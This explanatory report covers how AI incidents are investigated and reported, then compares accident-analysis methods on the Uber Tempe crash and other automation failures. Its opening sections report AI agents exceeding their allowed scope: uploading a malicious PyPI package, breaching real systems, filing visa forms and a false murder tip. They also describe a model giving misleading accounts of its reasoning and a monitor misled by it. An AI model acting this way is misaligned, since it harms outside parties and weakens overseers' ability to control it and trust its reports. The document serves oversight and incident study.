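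Investigators can also replay a run with one detail changed. Claude Mythos 5, another of the models, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Anthropic's researchers replayed that run with an added reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came directly before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns came between them. Without a reminder it never stopped. This suggests that the model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction it has already read.

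Replays have limits as evidence. A replay that starts partway through includes whatever the model had already done, and simulated responses never exactly match the original environment. In some of these experiments, another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and the researchers used language models to classify most of the results.

### Why the model's explanation needs testing

In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. This explanation relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Anthropic has since concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

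The researchers tested Mythos 5's account. During the incident, the model clearly recognised incoming evidence as coming from the real internet in about 1% of cases. Fresh copies of the same model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The researchers also questioned the model partway through the run. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

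The most useful test varied the supposed cause, the model's belief that it was in a simulation. If that belief led the model to attack, weakening it should have reduced the attacks. Just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. The belief therefore had some influence, but the model's statements about it were a poor guide to what it would do.

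Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. A model can give a wrong explanation without lying, just as a human witness can sincerely rationalise. Investigators should record the explanation and then look for evidence that would contradict it.

They should be equally careful with AI tools that read transcripts for them. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

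### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, federal agencies must use that term in official communications under a recent executive order.

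An article by lawyers in the National Law Review sets out the two central definitions:

- In an **SI control incident**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.
- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

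These terms differ from those of accident analysis. A control incident doesn't require a loss, and Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. His example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, while an accident analyst who saw no loss in it would call it a near miss. The agencies' "near-miss" comes one step earlier and could be an agent that obtains a password for the real site but never uses it.

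"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Investigators may therefore have to check everything the agent read before they can classify an event.

The agencies ask organisations to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. Logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped and detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did. Humans should verify key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Using a different family makes sense because copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident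 practices* adds that organisations should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for agent misbehaviour.

Hoefer notes that the guidance also covers root-cause analysis and after-action reports. Before restarting, an organisation should show that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and should document the risk it still accepts. Voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to systems.

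The agencies also warn that recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, if developers simply penalise whatever a monitor flags, the model may learn to avoid the monitor.

The critic in TechRadar objects that the practices neglect victims. By the critic's count, about half of roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The document's list of monitoring layers omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems. Under the document, a laboratory also has to revoke only the credentials it controls, so victims have to find and cancel the rest.

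The practices ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, but they give victims little guidance on what to do with this information. Mitiga may benefit if companies take the objection seriously, but the objection is sound, because a victim that finds an intruder in its logs needs to know how to respond before it knows whether the intruder was an AI agent.

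NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that one part may cover cyber incidents involving AI systems and another may cover harm from misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

### Occurrence, detection and notification

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. In the tip, the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Whether this was a control incident depends on how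 one reads "significant" and "implicit" in the definition.

A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

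In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. That is close to Philadelphia's 81 days, but it combines the time OpenAI took to notice the breach with the time it took to tell anyone. The first delay calls for better monitoring, and the second for a clear duty to report and a named person who must do it.

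Delays also lead to lost evidence. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. On that schedule, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save their records of the event, and Services Australia would have had six. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted by then.

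### What the law requires

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic reported the incident nine days after learning of it. The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
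| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary |
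| US Senate bill | Large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | Security incidents | 72 hours (proposed) |

Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If it doesn't have all the facts by the reporting deadline, it can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

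Article 73 covers only systems that are legally high-risk. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 should therefore have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 doesn't depend on the high-risk category.

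California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Developers must report deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026) reports that Californian officials considered the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to be below this threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law doesn't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

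The White House has demanded more disclosure of AI incidents than its rules require. Hoefer reports that its Super Intelligence Force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents include only events that somebody noticed and made public. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, cites over 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, but the count comes from news outlets, which are more likely to hear about a crash than about a near miss inside a laboratory. A critic in TechRadar counts over 80 recent incidents with agents, compared with the roughly 30 that companies disclosed, though this is a personal tally.

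The count also depends on how hard companies look, so a company that searches less can report fewer incidents and look safer. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which came to light while staff were gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious.

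The same figures show how easily an incident rate can mislead. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search covered many kinds of work besides cybersecurity tests. Incident reports seldom include the total number of cases searched, so a failure rate can't be calculated from a database of them.

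Accepting reports from more people would help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that accept reports from users, victims and others who know about an incident, as well as from companies. SB 53 also gives the public a way to report, but only for incidents that meet its high threshold.

### Who should investigate

GovAI's brief argues that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents taught concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. It makes seven recommendations:

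1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell reliably which agent did what.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences.
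7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendations on preservation and attribution matter most in practice, because even an independent investigator can't recover logs that nobody kept. Near-miss reporting needs a threshold, or minor events could overwhelm the regulator. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had already called for a mandatory regime for AI incidents that threaten US national security, based on practice in other security-critical sectors.

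The usual model for independent investigation is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other major transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the people who write and enforce the rules. It can compel companies to hand over records and witnesses to testify. It establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it doesn't decide who is liable and can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines help with the fact-finding because they have the technical knowledge, and taking part also gives them a chance to influence it.

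Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has some of these features. METR gets wide access to transcripts and may interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. But the access comes from a contract that Anthropic chose to sign, which runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended only if both sides agree. An investigator with the NTSB's powers wouldn't need the company's consent, and could demand the network logs that members of Congress asked about.

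In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. It would create a five-member federal body, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies. It was still a proposal when ExecutiveGov described it after the October practices were published. A board for major incidents would probably not investigate a false tip caught by a spam filter, so near misses would still need their own reporting system.

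Companies will find it hard to be candid under any of these arrangements. Hoefer points out that a useful report states what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The lawyers in the National Law Review advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the industry may learn much less from its accidents.

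American aviation deals with the conflict in two ways. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. Pilots can report lesser events to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

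A safe harbour for AI companies could follow the same lines. It would protect a company's prompt report and its analysis of the causes, but not the logs. A company that hid an incident or destroyed records would get no protection. Companies could report near misses through the kind of channel that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls information sharing, a continuing exchange to prevent incidents that is separate from formal notification of the authorities. Victims should get the timeline in either case, since they need it to repair their systems and, if they choose, to sue.

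## Moving from the sequence of events to the causes

A timeline shows investigators what happened and when, but they still have to explain why it happened, and their explanation depends partly on the method they use. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a good case for comparing methods because the car recorded its software's decisions in detail and researchers have since analysed the crash in many ways.

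### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

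| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts either that she will stay still or that she will travel along the next lane |
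| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle and makes the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
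| 0.02 | The driver turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds before it registered an emergency. Uber had designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. The design also did not account for jaywalkers.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The driver got no warning when the delay began.

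The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, or nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

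Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test a car with a person inside. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had published guidance on automated vehicles but let developers choose whether to submit a safety assessment.

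The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

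### A plain chain of events

In a simple chain of events, the driver looks down, Herzberg walks into the road, the software mispredicts her path and suppresses braking, the driver looks up too late, and the car hits her.

A chain of events helps analysts check which changes would have made a difference. Removing Uber's one-second delay, for example, would have done little unless the software had also reacted earlier or braked harder, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Without the delay, 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the car's speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. The car was doing 43 mph when the software registered the emergency, so by this rough calculation it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

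However, the chain of events includes only the people and machines on the road that night. It doesn't explain why the Volvo's emergency braking was off or why the driver was alone. An analyst who used only this chain would probably recommend better software and a more attentive driver.

### HFACS

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the crash for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation. One was the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which its developers based on Reason's Swiss cheese model and first used in aviation. The analyst sorts every failure into fixed categories at four levels. Stanton's main results were:

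| Level | Failures in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Uber did not identify risky behaviour in its test programme |
| Unsafe supervision | The driver had too many tasks, and the test plans did not anticipate risky behaviour by drivers |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | A brick path looked like a crossing; engineers had disabled the Volvo's braking; the software misclassified Herzberg; drugs impaired her |
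| Unsafe acts | Herzberg crossed away from the crosswalk; the driver watched a show and lost track of the road |

The categories prompt the analyst to look beyond the driver. Stanton classified the phone use as a "routine violation", meaning habitual rule-breaking, so the next question is why nobody stopped it. Fixed categories also make it easier to add up findings from many accidents.

HFACS has two weaknesses in this case. The standard version stops at the organisation, so it has no place for Arizona or NHTSA, although some analysts have added a government level. Its categories for unsafe acts are meant for people, so even though Uber's software was driving the car, Stanton had to put the software's error under "technological environment", as if it were part of the surroundings.

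### AcciMap

An AcciMap is a diagram with the accident at the bottom, government and society at the top, and arrows leading from causes down to their effects. It applies Rasmussen's idea that several levels of society share control of a hazard. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, gives these steps:

1. Review the evidence and any earlier analysis of the accident.
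2. Fill in the bottom rows with the immediate causes, including physical events and people's actions.
3. Pick the first immediate cause.
4. Find what contributed to it at each higher level, and draw lines linking these factors to their effects.
5. Do the same for every other immediate cause.
6. Check that the account makes sense, that nothing is missing and that the causal logic holds.

The analyst checks that each effect, and the accident itself, would probably not have happened without the cause. Every chain should extend at least to the organisational level, and no cause should appear twice. HPOG also advises wording each box to show what went wrong, for example "inadequate training" rather than just "training". Boxes at the organisational level and above should not focus on individuals.

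Stanton begins with an Actor Map, which shows everyone who might have influenced the accident, arranged by level. The table simplifies his AcciMap and adds findings from the NTSB.

| Level | Causes |
|---|---|
| International and national standards | No technical standards for designing and testing automated cars |
| Federal and state government | Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there |
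| Regulators | California revoked the test cars' registrations in a dispute over permits; Arizona required no application |
| Company management and city planning | Uber put one person in each car; Tempe had laid a brick path where it prohibited crossing |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers disabled the Volvo's braking; supervisors rarely checked recordings |
| Driving | The driver watched her phone; the software mispredicted Herzberg's path; Herzberg crossed |
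| Equipment and surroundings | The phone was within view; the car gave no early warning |

One causal chain starts with the competition to release the first fully autonomous car. Uber wanted more test cars on the road, so it put only one person in each, which left nobody else to notice the driver's phone. Another starts with the dispute in California, which led Uber to test in a state with fewer requirements. Neither would appear in a plain sequence of events or a standard HFACS table.

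The logic is harder to check near the top of the diagram. A second person in the car might well have spotted Herzberg, but nobody can say whether that person would have been there if an international standard had existed. Another weakness, according to Stanton, is that AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them.

### CAST

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) concentrates on those factors. It is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened, and the analyst tries to work out why each controller's decision made sense at the time. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, use five steps:

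1. Assemble the basic information, which consists of the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint and the events leading to the loss.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Analyse each controller's safety responsibilities, its role in the loss and the reasons for what it did.
4. Look for flaws in the control structure as a whole, such as poor early design choices, missing feedback and bad coordination.
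5. Create an improvement programme.

In Tempe, the loss was Herzberg's death and the hazard was a car on course to hit a person. The safety constraint was that the car must keep a safe distance from people. In the control structure, the software controlled the car and the driver supervised the software. Uber's engineers and managers set the conditions for both, while Arizona and NHTSA oversaw the company. The table applies the third step to the evidence in the NTSB's report.

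| Controller | Role in the loss | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Mispredicted Herzberg's path | It discarded her earlier positions at each reclassification |
| Safety driver | Watched a show instead of the road | She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody had ever reprimanded her |
| Uber's engineers | Disabled the Volvo's braking | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands |
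| Uber's managers | Removed the second person | This allowed more test cars, and a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events |
| Arizona | Reviewed no safety plan | It may have hoped for investment, as Stanton suggests |
| NHTSA | Left safety assessments voluntary | It wanted the industry to establish its own norms |

These reasons explain the decisions without excusing them. The driver broke a rule she knew. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction. Her reasons in the table are partly inferred, because complacency can't be read directly from a log.

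The fourth step shows the most important flaw. The engineers relied on the driver as the main protection in an emergency, while the managers weakened that protection by removing the second person and rarely checking whether the driver was watching. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left the car without a dependable way to stop for a pedestrian.

### Choosing among eight methods

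Stanton also used bow-tie diagrams, fault trees, FRAM, STEP and EAST. STEP plots events on a timeline with a row for each person or device. In EAST, the analyst draws networks of tasks, information and relationships and marks the points that failed. In the Tempe crash, there were problems with 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 people or devices.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in the paper version of *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, compared all eight methods using four sets of criteria:

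| Criteria | What they cover | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Six levels, from equipment to government | AcciMap and CAST, which cover all six |
| Theoretical | Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents arise, such as multiple causes and poor feedback between levels | AcciMap, which covers six |
| Methodological | Seven criteria, including reliability, validity and complexity | AcciMap and fault trees |
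| Practical | Six criteria, including ease of use, time and training | AcciMap |

AcciMap, together with the Actor Map, has been recommended for investigating road collisions in Britain. Because AcciMap is a static diagram, it can't show the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. It also has no built-in list of categories for classifying causes, so different analysts may get different results.

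The comparison somewhat favours AcciMap because the six levels and seven principles come from Rasmussen, who created the method. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good score on the principles is unsurprising. The ratings are also the judgements of three experts, who rated AcciMap only medium on evidence of practical impact, below bow-tie diagrams and fault trees. None of the criteria measures how well a method explains why people made their decisions, which is CAST's main purpose.

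### Where analyses go wrong

An analysis that stops at the driver misses the conditions she worked in, even though she was breaking a rule and could probably have prevented the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the recordings infrequently. A replacement would have been alone in the same car, with the same long stretches of nothing to do. Someone who read only the first sentence of the NTSB's probable cause could blame the driver alone, but the board itself went much further.

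The search for a single "root cause" has a similar effect. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, as would software that kept track of her movement or, if the simulation is right, the Volvo's braking. The absence of each passes the test of a cause, and the evidence gives no reason to call one of them the root. Naming a higher-level cause like "inadequate safety culture" doesn't solve the problem either. The description may be accurate, but nobody can repair a culture until investigators have identified the practices that need to change, such as the infrequent checks.

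Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias. In hindsight bias, people who know the outcome exaggerate what others should have foreseen. In outcome bias, they judge the quality of a decision by its result, so a sound decision can look foolish after bad luck.

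Investigators can avoid hindsight bias by judging each decision on evidence from before the accident. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and no pedestrian had been killed or injured on that stretch of road in ten years. In 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car. A manager could have found this reassuring. By the rule of three, however, 50,000 trips without a death show only, with 95% confidence, that the death rate was below about 1 in 17,000 trips, and many of those trips had a second person on board. Managers also knew that drivers used their phones, and drivers routinely met jaywalkers. The criticism of Uber's oversight therefore doesn't depend on hindsight.

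Appicharla thinks Leveson overemphasises hindsight bias and that this leads analysts to neglect other biases. He also warns that an analysis based on an accident report is limited to what the investigators could find out. Stanton's study shows how much this can matter, because he had to rely on a short preliminary report and press coverage. He described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB later reported that the streetlights were bright enough for the driver to see Herzberg. He also concluded from CAST that the failures were mainly in control rather than feedback, but the final report adds serious feedback failures, since managers rarely looked at the recordings.

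The choice of method limits the findings in the same way. An analyst who uses HFACS is unlikely to mention Arizona, and one who draws only an AcciMap may miss the interference between the two radar systems. A good precaution is to analyse the accident with a second method based on a different model, then return to the witnesses and records to fill the gaps.

### The Software Engineering Institute's study

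Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examined 100 cases of harm or near misses from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The same 7 losses and 14 hazards kept recurring. Death or injury and property damage were the most common losses, followed by loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits. Vehicles and other mobile systems often caused physical harm by failing to keep a minimum distance, as in Tempe. Systems used in courts, workplaces and social services often caused harm by imposing penalties or withholding benefits.

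None of these losses or hazards is unique to AI, so a team can start from existing lists from other fields. Walsh and Schulker think the unsafe control actions and the solutions may be more specific to AI.

They then used CAST to analyse the American health model that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted spending instead of medical need. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile entered the extra-care programme automatically. Those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. The analysis of each controller gave these reasons:

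- The engineers had no better measure of need and knew little about the medical and social context.
- The administrators approved a model whose workings they couldn't see.
- The doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves.

None of the three groups received feedback on how well the model's decisions worked in practice. Walsh and Schulker propose counting the chronic conditions of enrolled patients. If Black patients in the programme had more conditions than white patients, this would suggest that the model required Black patients to be sicker to qualify. Doctors could also make the final decision with the model's advice, but that would help only if they didn't share its bias.

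The case shows that CAST can work for software that doesn't control a physical machine. The case is weaker evidence that CAST finds causes other methods would miss, because researchers had already identified the problem with spending, and Walsh and Schulker didn't try another method for comparison. They also cite no interviews in their slides to support the reasons they attribute to the doctors and administrators.

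### Turning a cause into a recommendation

HPOG advises going through the finished AcciMap and marking every cause that somebody could change, control or compensate for. Each marked cause should get at least one recommendation that states exactly what to do and who is responsible. The analyst then groups the recommendations by responsible organisation, so that each receives its own list.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make safety assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It recommended that Arizona require applications and have experts review them. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. In a letter dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, after 86 days.

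A reply to a recommendation shows that its owner received it, but somebody still has to check whether the change reduces the risk. Uber made the first two changes in the table after the crash, and the NTSB recommended the third to Arizona. The checks are suggestions.

| Cause | Change | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software discarded earlier positions | Keep them when the classification changes | Uber's software engineers | Replay the crash and many variations, and measure when braking starts |
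| Nobody noticed the driver's long glances at her phone | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor | Uber's operational safety team | Count long glances per hour, and test whether supervisors respond |
| Arizona reviewed no safety plans | Expert review before a company gets a permit | The state of Arizona | See whether reviewers have rejected or changed any plans |

Retraining the driver is a common recommendation because it is cheap and sounds responsible. Uber's drivers already had three weeks of training, including practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Of the 18 drivers caught breaking the phone policy, nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The NTSB ruled out the Tempe driver's knowledge of the system as a factor. More training would have addressed a problem she didn't have, and she would still have been alone in a car that needed constant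 attention.

The recommendation to "retrain the model" often has the same weakness. Uber could have added thousands of pictures of people pushing bicycles to the training data, and the software might then have recognised Herzberg. But the next pedestrian might have been pushing a shopping trolley, and the software would still have erased the record of that person's movements each time it changed the classification. Uber made the prediction less dependent on the label, which was a better repair. In the health case, retraining on more insurance claims would have reproduced the same error. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting a different measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. This also requires retraining, but it corrects the choice of what to predict. However, they don't name owners for their recommendations, so a health system would have to assign them.

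Retraining is a reasonable recommendation when investigators have shown that a particular gap in the training data caused the failure. The recommendation should specify what data to add, who will test the new model on cases outside its training data, and which barrier will protect people if the model fails again.

Testing a fix should also include checking whether it creates new dangers. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company also reported no increase in false alarms, the problem that had led it to add the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it would have to check for false alarms again before returning to 45 mph.

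## What investigations of automated systems have found

The Uber crash had causes well beyond the car's software, and so did other investigated failures of automated systems. The table lists five such failures.

| Failure | Automation involved | Harm to people | Harm to assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Flight software without machine learning | 346 killed | Two aircraft destroyed and the whole fleet grounded |
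| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | Driverless car | One pedestrian seriously injured | Cruise lost its driverless permits in California |
| Ford BlueCruise crashes, February and March 2024 | Hands-free driving with a driver on watch | 3 killed, 2 slightly injured | Six cars involved |
| Outage at OpenAI, July 2026 | AI agents under test | None | An internal service went down |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents under test | None reported | Agents copied private code and data |

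Pollution played no significant part in any of the five. This is weak evidence about whether an AI system could cause it, because these systems carry people or run code, and none handles large amounts of fuel or chemicals. At Buncefield, a fuel depot, a stuck gauge and a disabled switch led to extensive damage. Damage to soil or water may also take years to appear, and by then nobody may connect it to a decision made by software.

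### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it rising too steeply. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the reading was false. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people.

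Like the computer at the English reactor, MCAS followed its specification. The pilots were the main barrier against a false activation. In its hazard analysis, Boeing assumed that they would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. But the false reading also set off other warnings in the cockpit, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

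Kroll and colleagues say business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's success in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence. But MCAS worked differently in the 737 MAX, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences. Regulators needed evidence about the new aircraft and its crews, which the component's good record in the KC-46 didn't provide.

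After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and the aircraft stayed in service. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came a little over four months later, and regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots must also practise in a simulator.

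### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that pulling over was a safety feature, meant to put the car in a low-risk position after a problem. In STPA's terms, it was an unsafe control action because the car performed it with a person underneath.

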